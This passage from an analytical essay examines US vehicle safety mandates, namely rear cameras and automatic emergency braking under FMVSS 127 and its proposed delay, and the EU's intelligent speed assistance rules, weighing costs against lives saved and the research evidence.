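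The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act, which became law in 2008, ordered NHTSA to expand the area behind a vehicle that the driver can see. The agency could choose mirrors, sensors, cameras or something else, and set different requirements for different types of vehicle. Congress did not say how to weigh safety against cost. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the best equipment would cost about $350 per car, or more than $5 billion a year by Sunstein's calculation.

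The final rule was due in February 2011, but the law let the Secretary of Transportation set a later date by explaining the delay to Congress. NHTSA proposed cameras in December 2010, at an estimated cost of $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion a year, and then repeatedly postponed the final rule. According to Sunstein, officials worried about the high cost, the small number of lives saved and the thin evidence that drivers would use the cameras well. In June 2013 the agency moved the deadline to January 2015, and that September safety groups sued to force a decision, Automotive Fleet reported.

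NHTSA published the rear camera rule in April 2014. Since May 2018, the rule has required every new light vehicle to show the driver an area 10 feet wide and 20 feet long directly behind it, within two seconds of shifting into reverse.

### How many deaths cameras prevent

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) estimates that light vehicles backed over and killed 210 people a year. Of the people killed this way by vehicles of all types, 31 percent were under five and 26 percent were 70 or older.

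The agency multiplied two probabilities to estimate how many of these deaths cameras could prevent. It studied 50 real crashes and judged that a driver who responded perfectly to the camera could have avoided 76 to 90 percent of them. It then tested how often real drivers respond in time by surprising them with an obstacle that had a picture of a child on it. Every driver without a camera hit an obstacle that popped up behind the car, and 30 to 67 percent of drivers with a camera still hit it, depending on the test.

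NHTSA concluded that cameras would prevent 28 to 33 percent of the deaths, which implies that drivers respond in time in about 37 percent of avoidable cases. Cameras in every vehicle would then save 58 to 69 people a year. But the agency expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 without the rule, so it credited the rule with saving only 13 to 15 of those lives and preventing 1,125 to 1,332 injuries.

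The estimate relies heavily on staged tests. Early insurance data showed no significant change in claims for Mercedes cars with cameras and a rise in collision claims for Mazdas with them. But these data covered all kinds of crashes, so they could easily have missed an effect on cases where a driver backs over a person, which are rare.

### Cost per life saved

A simple way to compare rules is to divide each rule's cost by the number of deaths it prevents. NHTSA's measure, the net cost per equivalent life saved, also counts each injury as a fraction of a death and subtracts savings such as avoided property damage from the cost. The ranges include estimates at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent.

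| | Stability control, 2007 | Rear cameras, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| New vehicles equipped without the rule | 71% | 73% |
| Yearly cost of the rule | $985 million | $546–620 million |
| Deaths prevented per year | 1,547–2,534 | 13–15 |
| Cost divided by deaths prevented | $0.39–0.64 million | $36–48 million |
| NHTSA's net cost per equivalent life | $0.18–0.45 million | $15.9–26.3 million |
| Official value of preventing a death at the time | $3.75 million | about $9 million |

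The costs are in 2005 dollars for ESC and 2010 dollars for cameras, a difference far too small to affect the comparison. By simple division, the camera rule cost at least 55 times as much per death prevented. NHTSA valued the camera rule's benefits at $265 million to $396 million a year, which was $161 million to $315 million less than its cost.

Cost per life saved can mislead an agency that is choosing between solutions to the same problem. In 2009, NHTSA officials brought Sunstein early figures for mirrors, sensors and cameras. Cameras had the lowest cost per life saved, about $15 million, but also the largest net loss. Mirrors had the smallest net loss only because they cost little and did almost nothing. Under White House guidance, Sunstein was supposed to look at the net figure. By that measure, mirrors were the best of the three, and having no rule would have been better still, but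 the law didn't allow that. He encouraged the agency to consider cameras anyway, over the objections of some of his staff.

In the 2010 analysis, putting cameras only in light trucks, a group that includes SUVs and vans, cost $9.6 million to $12.5 million per equivalent life, compared with $11.8 million to $14.6 million for all vehicles. The light-truck option also cut the net loss by more than half.

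### The case for issuing the rule anyway

NHTSA's legal argument was that Congress had ordered it to act. It found that drivers with extra mirrors or sensors still hit the obstacle in tests, so only cameras would achieve what the law required. It also read the law as forbidding it to exempt ordinary cars. Such an order is a good reason for an agency to issue a rule, but it does not make the rule worth its cost. Sunstein found no sign that anyone in Congress had compared costs with benefits, and a senator who had been there at the time did not understand what he meant when he asked about it.

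The agency also argued that the victims were often small children, who cannot protect themselves. Sunstein cites preliminary research in which parents valued a young child's life at $18 million, twice the standard figure. But the rule would save only four or five children under five a year, so using that value adds about $45 million to the benefits, and using $27 million adds only $90 million. In NHTSA's main estimate, at a 3 percent discount rate, costs exceed benefits by $202 million. Closing that gap would require valuing each child's life at about $50 million. Valuing children more because they have more years ahead of them would also imply valuing the many elderly victims less.

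The standard value of a statistical life reflects what people pay to reduce risks to themselves, so it leaves out the terrible suffering of a parent who kills his or her own child. But such cases are few, and counting each child's death twice to allow for the parent's suffering would raise the benefits by another $45 million at most. Nonfatal injuries to children would add something, but probably not enough to close the gap.

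That leaves convenience, since a camera makes parking easier every day. Sunstein supposes that this is worth $20 a year to a driver and multiplies by eight million cars to get $160 million. But the rule put cameras in only about 4.3 million extra vehicles a year, and each camera lasts for the life of the car, not one year. The second correction matters more, and it strengthens his argument. The shortfall in NHTSA's main estimate is $47 to $65 per extra vehicle, so the convenience would need to be worth only about $5 a year to the owner to cover it.

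Convenience could therefore easily justify the cost, but it is an odd reason for a mandate, because the person who enjoys it also decides whether to buy the camera. Sunstein answers that a camera is an "experience good", something people cannot value properly until they have used it. He surveyed 403 Americans online, and about 95 percent said they would want a discount of at least $50 to accept a new car without a camera. Of the 21 people who would settle for less, only one owned a car with a camera. In a second survey, 87 percent said they would pay at least $50 for one.

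This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Sunstein acknowledges, people who like cameras are more likely to buy cars that have them. At the other end of the scale, 69 of the 141 people who wanted more than $500 to give up a camera did not own a car with one.

The $50 benchmark is also too low. A camera cost $43 to $45 in a vehicle that already had a screen, but $132 to $142 in one that did not. NHTSA's total works out at $126 to $144 per vehicle affected by the rule, so nearly all of those vehicles must have lacked a screen. In Sunstein's second survey, 60 percent of respondents said they would pay $100 or more for a camera, but only 31 percent would pay $200 or more. At least 40 percent, and perhaps a majority, would therefore not have paid the full price.

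Sunstein is probably right that the rule did more good than NHTSA estimated. But his argument depends mostly on the benefit of easier parking and on the claim that buyers did not know how much they would value a camera. That claim grew weaker as cameras spread and more people tried them in friends' or rented cars.

### Which cars count as the rule's effect

A mandate changes only the cars that would otherwise have gone without the equipment. Most of the lives that supporters could credit to the two rules, up to 69 a year for cameras and thousands for stability control, would have been saved without them. The costs and loss of choice caused by the rules are also smaller for the same reason. A buyer whose car was going to have a camera anyway lost little when cameras became compulsory.

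To make this correction, NHTSA had to guess what carmakers would have done without a mandate. This baseline is hard to get right because carmakers can anticipate a mandate. NHTSA conceded that carmakers' plans for ESC might already reflect the 2005 law. If ESC would have stayed at its 2006 level of 29 percent of vehicles without the law and the rule, then together they would account for ESC in the other 71 percent, and for more than twice as many lives saved as NHTSA claimed. That is an extreme assumption, since the share was rising fast before the law could have had much effect.

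NHTSA tried a second baseline, attributing half of the recent growth in camera installation to the law and the expected rule. Under this baseline, only 59 percent of vehicles would have had cameras by 2018 without the rule. The rule's estimated cost rises to between $827 million and $924 million, and its benefits to between $398 million and $595 million. Because costs and benefits grow by about the same proportion, a wrong baseline can greatly distort the estimated size of a rule's effects while hardly changing whether the rule is worth adopting. The agency also added cameras to its safety ratings before it finished the rule, which made it even harder to separate market adoption from government influence.

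NHTSA's yearly figures also depend on its assumption that, without the rule, the share of vehicles with cameras would have stayed at 73 percent forever. If the share would instead have risen steadily from 73 percent in 2018 to 100 percent in 2024, the rule prevented about 50 deaths in total, at a cost of around $2 billion, rather than 13 to 15 deaths every year. Equipment can become nearly universal without a binding rule, as automatic emergency braking later did through a voluntary agreement.

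Carmakers had offered cameras mainly as paid options or on more expensive vehicles, so the cost of the camera mandate probably fell mostly on buyers of cheap cars, for whom another $130 matters more. ESC was worth far more to those buyers than they paid for it, but many of them might have chosen to do without the convenience of a camera.

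## Automatic emergency braking: the voluntary commitment and the federal rule

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reached nearly all new American cars without a binding rule. In 2016, 20 carmakers agreed to install it, and by 2022 about 90 percent of new light vehicles had it. Congress still ordered a mandate in 2021, and the standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 requires the equipment to perform far better than the carmakers had promised. The companies have fought that standard ever since.

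### How the car decides to brake

An AEB system uses a camera, radar or both to detect objects ahead and measure how quickly the car is approaching them. NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, describes three functions: warning the driver when a crash looks likely, applying the brakes if the driver does nothing, and adding braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

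The hard part of automatic braking is deciding when to brake. Engineers use the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. A car traveling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. To avoid a stationary object, it must therefore start braking while the time to collision is at least v/(2a). With hard braking of 0.9 g, the car must start at least 0.6 seconds and 23 feet from the object at 25 mph, and 1.3 seconds and 93 feet from it at 50 mph.

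Within 1.3 seconds, the car ahead may turn off the road, a pedestrian may stop at the curb, or the driver may change lanes. A system that waits until a crash is certain brakes too late, but one that acts on weaker evidence will sometimes brake for no reason, and the car behind may hit the braking car. Better sensors and software reduce both kinds of error. With any given equipment, though, a carmaker that sets the system to miss fewer hazards will get more false activations.

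The federal rule requires automatic emergency braking to prevent a collision altogether, while the 2016 commitment called only for systems that take some speed off before impact. A system that meets the federal rule therefore has to act earlier.

### The 2016 commitment

NHTSA and IIHS, the insurers' research institute, brokered the agreement with carmakers that sold more than 99 percent of the country's light vehicles. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), each carmaker pledged to put AEB on at least 95 percent of its vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and on 95 percent of those rated at up to 10,000 pounds by 2026.

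IIHS ran two tests, at 12 and 25 mph. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of them or by 5 mph in both. Carmakers also had to attest that the warning met some of NHTSA's timing requirements. The agreement did not require the car to detect pedestrians.

A car could pass this modest test by slowing from 25 mph to 15 mph before hitting the target. Slowing that much removes 64 percent of the car's kinetic energy, which makes a crash much less severe. IIHS has estimated that cars with AEB rear-end other vehicles 50 percent less often.

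All 20 carmakers fulfilled the voluntary commitment. IIHS announced on December 2, 2026, that Stellantis, the last to do so, had installed AEB on all its vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds built in the year to August. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had finished earlier, and the other 15 do not sell vehicles of that weight in the United States. Some carmakers did more than the commitment required. Its 95 percent target covered a maker's whole range, so a company could have met it without installing AEB on many of its heavy pickups and vans.

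The agreement left buyers who did not want AEB with almost as little choice as a mandate would have. Yet Congress had not voted on it, and NHTSA did not have to publish a cost-benefit analysis or answer public comments first. Carmakers gave up less than buyers did, because they could still leave AEB off one vehicle in 20, let drivers switch it off, and decide how readily it should brake.

### What the federal rule requires

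The infrastructure law of November 2021, which also mandated technology to prevent drunk driving, directed the Department of Transportation to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles and to set minimum performance standards. Congress let NHTSA decide how strict those standards would be. The agency proposed a rule in June 2023, received more than 1,000 comments, and issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024.

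| | 2016 commitment | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | At least 95% of each maker's | All |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact in tests, in daylight and in the dark |
| Highest speed at which the system must work | 25 mph | 90 mph for vehicles, 45 mph for pedestrians |
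| False activation | No requirement | Two tests |
| Deadline | 2023 and 2026 | September 2029, with a proposal to move it to 2031 |

The rule requires the system to brake at speeds up to 90 mph when a collision is imminent. NHTSA tests for contact only up to 62 mph, and above that speed the system need not prevent the crash.

The rule bans any control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, although the system may turn itself off in certain situations. NHTSA rejected carmakers' request for a manual off switch. The earlier electronic stability control mandate allowed one, so the AEB rule restricts drivers more.

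NHTSA's case for the rule starts with rear-end crashes and crashes involving pedestrians. In 2019 light vehicles were involved in nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes reported to police, which killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000. Drivers also killed 6,272 pedestrians that year, and 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The vast majority of deaths and injuries occur at speeds above 25 mph, the top speed in the commitment's tests.

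When NHTSA announced the rule, it projected that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It estimated the cost at about $354 million a year, or $23 per vehicle. The cost is low because the agency expected most cars to need only better software and about one in 20 to need another sensor.

In its November 2024 reply to the carmakers' petitions, NHTSA (2024) estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the cost. The carmakers argued that the agency had not fully considered the cost of complying. They may be right that its estimate of $23 per vehicle is too low, but the cost would have to reach about $390 per vehicle to equal the lower estimate of the benefits.

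Much of the benefit goes to people outside the equipped car. NHTSA's figures imply that the pedestrian requirements alone are worth about $3.7 billion a year, at least half of the total benefit. People in the car ahead also benefit when the equipped car stops in time. The external-cost argument is therefore much stronger for this mandate than it was for the airbag mandate.

### Can cars meet the standard?

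The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. They objected mainly to the requirement that cars avoid all contact in the tests. No car in NHTSA's 2020 research had met every requirement. The Alliance said that only one car in NHTSA's 2023 research had avoided contact at every speed and in every situation, and that this car had still failed some runs of the hardest test.

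NHTSA answered that the law lets it require technology that carmakers do not yet have. The best car it tested failed only three tests, all from a set of five in which the car ahead braked, and in those three it touched the other car at about 3 mph or less. That car cost less than the average new car, and its maker had not designed it to meet the rule. The agency also cited rapid progress in an IIHS test in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 43 mph. The share of cars that avoided contact in every run rose from 10 percent in the 2023 model year to 56 percent in 2024.

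These results suggest that the standard is achievable, but they don't show that every carmaker could meet it by 2029. A car can fail the federal standard by touching the target once, even if it usually stops in time. Carmakers asked NHTSA to pass cars that succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven, as the ordinary brake standard does for some of its tests, but the agency refused.

Toyota and Volkswagen proposed another concession, which was to allow contact at up to 6 mph. NHTSA replied that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed, and calculated what the change would cost pedestrians each year:

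- 2,192 more minor injuries
- 31 more moderate injuries
- 3 more serious injuries
- 1 more death

The agency valued these losses at $179 million a year, or 4.9 percent of the benefits of the pedestrian requirements. The carmakers' weaker standard would be the better rule for pedestrian tests if the last few miles an hour account for more than half of the rule's $354 million cost, or for many of its false activations, but neither side produced figures that would show whether they do.

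### False activations

The carmakers argued that a stricter standard would cause more unnecessary braking. Toyota said that systems would have to act earlier at high speeds, before anyone could know what the driver ahead meant to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who often avoid a collision themselves by changing direction.

The Alliance submitted a simulation of a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. In one version of the test, a car that meets the standard must respond within 0.35 seconds. A human driver following behind could not react that fast, so the Alliance expected rear-end crashes. The simulation only illustrates the danger of a sudden stop. It does not measure how often cars would stop suddenly without a reason, because the simulated car stops for a pedestrian.

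NHTSA was right to call the objection speculative, but it had no data of its own from which to estimate how often false activations happen. It assumed in its analysis that they would be as common under the rule as they already were. The rule includes two tests for false activations. In one the car must drive over a steel plate without braking hard, and in the other it must do the same between two parked cars. NHTSA says the tests are not comprehensive, but it believes they represent the most common situations that systems will meet.

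For a rough calculation, suppose that, once every car met the standard, the rule caused one extra false activation per 100,000 miles, or one every seven or eight years for a typical driver. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so there would be about 33 million extra false activations annually. In 2019, about one person died for every 1,200 rear-end crashes. At that rate, the extra false activations would offset the 362 lives saved if one in 75 of them led to a crash.

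Few sudden stops end in a crash, and more and more of the drivers behind will have AEB too. Sudden stops therefore seem unlikely to increase enough to cancel out the lives saved, but a much smaller increase could still injure people and annoy many drivers. The rule does not let drivers switch the system off, so those who dislike it would have to put up with it or disable it themselves.

NHTSA relies on recalls to deal with any car that brakes falsely too often. It has opened several investigations into false braking, and carmakers have recalled cars because their AEB might brake unexpectedly. The Alliance thought this unfair because a carmaker could face a recall for a fault it introduced while trying to meet the standard. The Alliance compared the problem to early airbags.

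The agency rejected the comparison with early airbags because every early airbag had to inflate with great force to pass the test, while no AEB test requires a car to brake when there is no danger. That is correct, but the Alliance has a point about incentives. A carmaker must pass many tests for braking when there is danger and only two for not braking when there is none, so it has more reason to make the system too sensitive than not sensitive enough. The threat of a recall offsets this only after drivers have experienced false activations and complained.

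The carmakers' position would be stronger if they had supplied data on how often their cars brake by mistake. They know this better than NHTSA does, but according to the agency they offered nothing new.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

NHTSA turned down nearly all the requests in November 2024 and made only small changes to the warning signals and test procedures. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), quotes the Alliance's president, John Bozzella, who called this "a disastrous decision" that would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make cars more expensive.

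On January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Its *Petition for Review* (2025) does not yet give any grounds. One of the three lawyers listed on it is Erika Jones, who wrote about the meaning of "practicable" in the Safety Act when she was NHTSA's chief counsel in the 1980s.

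The court has not decided the question. On his first day in office, Trump told agencies to review rules that had not yet taken effect. In February the Department of Transportation asked the court to suspend the case during its review. The Alliance did not object, and the court agreed four days later. In March 2026 the department told the court that it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years. Harris and colleagues report that the case was still suspended in April 2026.

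NHTSA published the proposal on November 24, 2026. It would move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for most carmakers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones, according to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is not final. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and how NHTSA checks that a car detects faults in its AEB.

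The agency's stated reason is that current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 cars for its safety ratings. Its announcement doesn't give pass rates. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", though two years earlier the agency had cited rapid progress to defend the 2029 deadline. The *State Farm* decision on airbags allows the agency to change its position but requires it to explain what the new evidence shows, and a general reference to difficulties would be a weak explanation.

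NHTSA also says the delay prevents a "premature rollout" of technology that falls short of the standard. This makes little sense, since carmakers will keep selling the same systems whether or not the standard applies. A better argument is that carmakers rushing to comply would set their systems to brake too readily. The agency is asking for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking, in effect admitting that the 2024 rule left those questions open.

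The announcement contains no estimate of deaths caused by the delay, but a rough one can be made from NHTSA's earlier projection. NHTSA's figure of 360 lives saved a year is for when every car on the road meets the standard. Each year's new cars would save about that many people over their time on the road. If no car met the standard early, a two-year delay would therefore lead to about 720 more deaths and 48,000 more injuries, spread over about two decades. The true figures should be lower, because some cars will meet all or most of the standard by 2029 anyway. By NHTSA's cost estimate, the delay would save carmakers and buyers about $700 million.

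Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of consumer organizations, insurers and others, points out that the 2024 rule gave carmakers more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. But the 90 percent figure is weak evidence that the delay is unnecessary, because it includes systems that meet only the 2016 test.

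Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also finds it odd that the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking, while giving ordinary cars more time. The two policies are easier to reconcile than the group suggests, because a driverless taxi can carry sensors that would cost too much in a family car, and its operator can limit where and how fast it drives. AEB in a family car has to work wherever the owner goes.

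### What driver assistance did in Texas

Most estimates of how well AEB works come from track tests or from comparisons among cars that crashed. Neither kind of study can easily account for careful people buying safer cars, or for drivers who pay less attention because the car will brake for them. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) tried to account for both problems in *AI at the Wheel*. Their study also included cars that never crashed, unlike the seat belt studies that two of them had criticized.

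The researchers matched the records of every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 with all the state's police crash reports. They used each vehicle's identification number to work out its model and trim (the version of the model, such as basic or luxury), then found out which trims offered driver assistance in which years. This gave them 6,268 types of vehicle, each a combination of model year, make, model and trim.

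The method relies on carmakers adding driver assistance to some trims of a model before others. The Acura MDX, a large SUV, got it on the top trim in the 2015 model year and on the middle trim in 2018, but not on the basic trim. The researchers examined whether the gap between the trims changed when the top one got the equipment. Simply comparing the top trim with the basic one would prove little, because buyers of the top trim may always have been safer drivers. Changes that affected all MDXs of a given year equally, such as a redesign, do not influence the researchers' comparison.

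Driver assistance reduced single-vehicle crashes by 14 percent and multi-vehicle crashes by 11 percent. It reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by about a third, with a plausible range of 14 to 46 percent based on the standard error. For fatal multi-vehicle crashes, the best estimate was a 1 percent reduction, with a range from a 22 percent reduction to a 28 percent increase.

These figures already include any offsetting behavior, such as extra crashes from drivers texting more because they had the equipment, and they still show a large net benefit. This contrasts with Winston and Maheshri's conclusion about airbags and antilock brakes, even though equipment that replaces some of the driver's attention might be expected to encourage carelessness even more.

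Maheshri and colleagues also looked for signs that safer drivers had moved to the equipped trims. In data on the income, education and households of more than 200,000 owners, most characteristics changed by less than 5 percent when driver assistance was introduced. Early and late buyers of equipped cars had similar crash rates before they bought them. The equipment had no significant effect on how far people drove.

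The estimated effect of driver assistance would also include the effect of anything else a carmaker added to the same trim in the same year, such as brighter headlights. The equation uses the number of crashes for each type of vehicle, not the number per car, so a trim that sold fewer copies after the equipment raised its price would have fewer crashes for that reason alone. The researchers report that the share of higher trims did not increase, but this does not rule out a decrease, which would have made the equipment look more effective than it is.

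The study's biggest limitation for judging the AEB rule is that it measures the combined effect of a package that also includes lane departure warnings, blind-spot systems and adaptive cruise control. Automatic braking may have contributed little to the large fall in fatal single-vehicle crashes. The researchers explain the fall with the example of a lane departure warning that wakes a drowsy driver before the car leaves the road. FMVSS 127 doesn't require these warnings, so the study's most impressive result may be evidence for equipment outside the rule.

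The 11 percent fall in multi-vehicle crashes is more relevant, and it fits the IIHS estimate for AEB better than it seems. A car's AEB helps only when that car is about to hit the one in front. If 45 percent of multi-vehicle crashes are rear-end crashes and the equipped car is the one behind in half of them, then preventing 50 percent of the crashes where it is behind would reduce its multi-vehicle crashes by about 11 percent.

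The same reasoning explains why the study found no clear effect on fatal multi-vehicle crashes. Many of these are head-on or side collisions, in which AEB is less effective. Preventing even half of the fatal rear-end crashes would probably reduce the total by only a few percent, which is too small a change for a study with such wide uncertainty to detect.

### Much larger effects in the first draft

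In a March 2024 draft with the same title, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2024) reported that driver assistance reduced all crashes by more than half and fatal crashes by nearly two-thirds. The published paper does not mention the change.

The draft's figures were probably larger because it did not separate the effect of the equipment from the effect of a car's age. Its comparisons did not hold the model year constant, so a 2015 car with driver assistance could be compared with a 2010 car of the same model without it. The newer car would have had other improvements, and in its first year it might have been on the road for only a few months, with less time to crash. The published version compares trims of the same model year, which makes its smaller figures more believable.

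In the draft, Maheshri and colleagues used the large effects to argue against a mandate. They reasoned that a person has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a car crash over a lifetime and owns about six cars, which makes the risk about 0.166 percent per car. They valued a life at $6 million, so reducing that risk by 66 percent would be worth about $6,600. Basic driver assistance cost $4,248 on average and an advanced package $7,000. They concluded that buyers understood the value of the equipment reasonably well and did not need the government to choose for them.

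The published results give a very different value. About half of fatal crashes involve a single vehicle. If the equipment prevents about a third of those and none of the others, it reduces the risk of dying by about 16 percent and is worth about $1,600 on the draft's assumptions. Avoided injuries and repairs would add to this. Buyers who paid $4,248 must have valued something besides their own survival, perhaps the comfort of adaptive cruise control, so we can learn little from their purchases about whether they judged the risk correctly.

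### Is the mandate premature?

The published paper drops this calculation and is more cautious. Maheshri and colleagues call it "premature" to conclude that the government should require either the full package or AEB alone, because nobody has yet compared the benefits measured on real roads with the substantial cost of installing the equipment, and because only a small though growing share of cars on the road have it. They add that no system on sale meets the federal standard. They also expect the benefits to other people to be modest, because only single-vehicle fatal crashes clearly became rarer.

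The cost argument would have been good in 2016, but carmakers now install AEB on nearly every new car, and buyers pay for it with or without a mandate. The rule adds only the cost of improving these existing systems, so its benefits should be compared with that cost rather than with the full price of driver assistance. The small share of older cars with AEB also matters little, because the rule applies only to new cars.

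The claim about other people is also doubtful. The study does not report pedestrian deaths separately, and most of the cars in it are too old to have the night-time pedestrian detection that the rule requires. An uncertain result for fatal multi-vehicle crashes does not show that AEB has no effect on them. But hardly any car in the data could have met the more demanding parts of NHTSA's standard, so the study provides no real-world confirmation of those parts.

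### What the rule adds to basic AEB

The mandate will do little by adding AEB to cars that lack it, because at least 19 in 20 new vehicles already have it. The 2016 commitment has therefore already done better than safety ratings did for stability control and rear cameras. A mandate would stop carmakers from dropping AEB to save money, which a voluntary commitment can't do, but none seems likely to try.

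The gain must therefore come from better performance, and carmakers are improving that without a rule too. In 2024 IIHS replaced its test with a higher-speed one that includes a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets. It has tested pedestrian detection since 2019 and later added night tests. Most new systems can now detect pedestrians, which the commitment never required. As with stability control and rear cameras, some of the lives that NHTSA credits to the rule would be saved without it, and some of the costs would still arise.

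Ratings work best for safety features that buyers want for themselves. Drivers may pay more for a car that avoids highway crashes, but they have less reason to pay for one that detects a stranger crossing a dark street. NHTSA makes this point when it says that the adoption of AEB for vehicles ahead may be a poor guide to how quickly pedestrian systems will spread. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest for the pedestrian requirements, which also account for at least half of the expected benefits.

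The case for the rule is weaker for the tests at 50 to 62 mph. At those speeds, the people in the car get more of the benefit, the system has to start braking earlier, and a false activation is more dangerous because the traffic behind is moving fast. NHTSA could keep the 2029 deadline for pedestrians and lower speeds and allow until 2031 for the fastest tests. In 2023 it proposed a similar phase-in over four years, but with the extra year for some of the pedestrian tests.

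## European speed assistance that drivers may switch off

The American standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) bans an off switch. The European Union also requires AEB and several other devices that American law does not, but it lets drivers switch most of them off.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), usually called the General Safety Regulation, requires all new motor vehicles to have:

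- intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which warns drivers who exceed the speed limit or slows the vehicle
- warnings for drowsy and distracted drivers
- a system that makes the driver aware of people and objects behind a reversing vehicle
- a light signal that tells drivers behind when the vehicle is braking hard
- an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and other data from just before, during and after a crash
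- a standard connection for an alcohol interlock

Cars and vans also need AEB and emergency lane-keeping, which helps the driver stay in lane when a collision may be imminent.

Each requirement applied first to new types, meaning models that makers submitted for approval for the first time, and later to every new vehicle. According to the European Commission, ISA became mandatory for new types on July 6, 2022, and for all new vehicles on July 7, 2024. Each stage came two years later for distraction warnings and for AEB that detects pedestrians and cyclists, so those requirements began applying to all new cars in July 2026.

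Drivers can turn off automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping, but only one at a time and through a sequence of actions, and both come back on the next time the car starts. Nobody may turn off the event data recorder, but it must not store anything that identifies the car or its owner. The alcohol rule requires only a connection for an interlock, not the interlock itself, so the car still starts if the driver is drunk. The American law on impaired driving, by contrast, calls for a device that could prevent an impaired person from driving.

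### How the car works out the speed limit

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules for ISA. A camera reads the signs, while satellite positioning and a digital map can supply the limit where a sign shows no number, as at the edge of a town or the end of a motorway. Makers don't have to use both, but the Commission considers the combination the most reliable. When the map and a numerical sign disagree, as they may at roadworks, the sign takes precedence. The system must have the new limit within two seconds of the car passing the sign.

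Some speed limits depend on rain, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer. A system that cannot determine which condition applies may use the limit for the most common one. When it has no usable information, it can display an assumed limit with a question mark beside it.

The maker has to keep the system accurate for 14 years. Owners get free data updates for the first seven, and after that the maker may charge a reasonable fee. By then many of these cars will belong to people who bought them used.

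### What happens when a driver speeds

Makers may choose among four responses:

| Response | Start | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing display, then a sound | Display within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 | 5 seconds of sound |
| Flashing display, then a vibrating or stiffer accelerator | Display within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 | 12 seconds at the pedal |
| Stiffer accelerator alone | Within 1.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
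| Speed control | Within 1.5 seconds | Until the driver overrides it |

Speed control reduces engine power and, in cars and vans, may also apply the brakes. It must not decelerate the vehicle at more than 3 meters per second squared, about a third of the rate AEB uses in hard braking. The driver overrides it by pressing the accelerator harder, and the maker must not design it so that the driver has to floor the pedal.

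The sound starts sooner the faster the car is going. At 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone it starts after about five seconds, and at 65 km/h after three. Once it stops, the system does not have to warn again while the driver holds that speed. It must be ready to warn again if, for example, the car drops below the limit and then exceeds it, or if the limit falls. A driver could therefore travel at 80 km/h in a 50 km/h zone for miles after hearing no more than five seconds of noise.

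The Commission kept the warnings short to limit annoyance. ISA is better timed than the eight-second seat belt chime because it warns drivers while they are speeding, but a single beep that they can ignore is still a weak deterrent to anyone who intends to speed.

### Why it comes back on

A driver may switch off either the warning alone or the whole intelligent speed assistance (ISA) system, including the display. Switching either back on must not take more steps than switching it off. Whatever the driver chose, ISA is on again the next time the car starts.

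The reset relies on drivers' inertia, as automatic seat belts did. A driver who turns ISA off because a wrong reading annoyed them gets it back on the next trip. The reset also keeps one person's choice from carrying over to the next driver or owner.

Drivers who have firmly decided against ISA must switch it off again on every trip. If that takes five seconds and they make 1,000 trips a year, they spend about 83 minutes a year on it with no safety benefit. Regulators could let the car store the choice for a particular driver's key, say for a month. This would spare those drivers most of the nuisance and still protect everyone else who uses the car, but more people would probably leave the system off.

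### How often the car gets the limit wrong

To be approved, a system must show the correct speed limit for at least 90 percent of the distance on a test drive of about 400 km. It must also do so for at least 80 percent of the distance on each of three kinds of road: urban roads, country roads, and motorways and similar fast roads. At least 15 percent of the drive must be in the dark.

Thatcham Research, a British testing organization that insurers fund, thinks this is the wrong measure. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, describes how its engineers drove three cars on British roads and checked the display each time the limit changed. They ignored delays of up to two seconds. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* identifies the best and worst:

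| | Correct by distance | Correct by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

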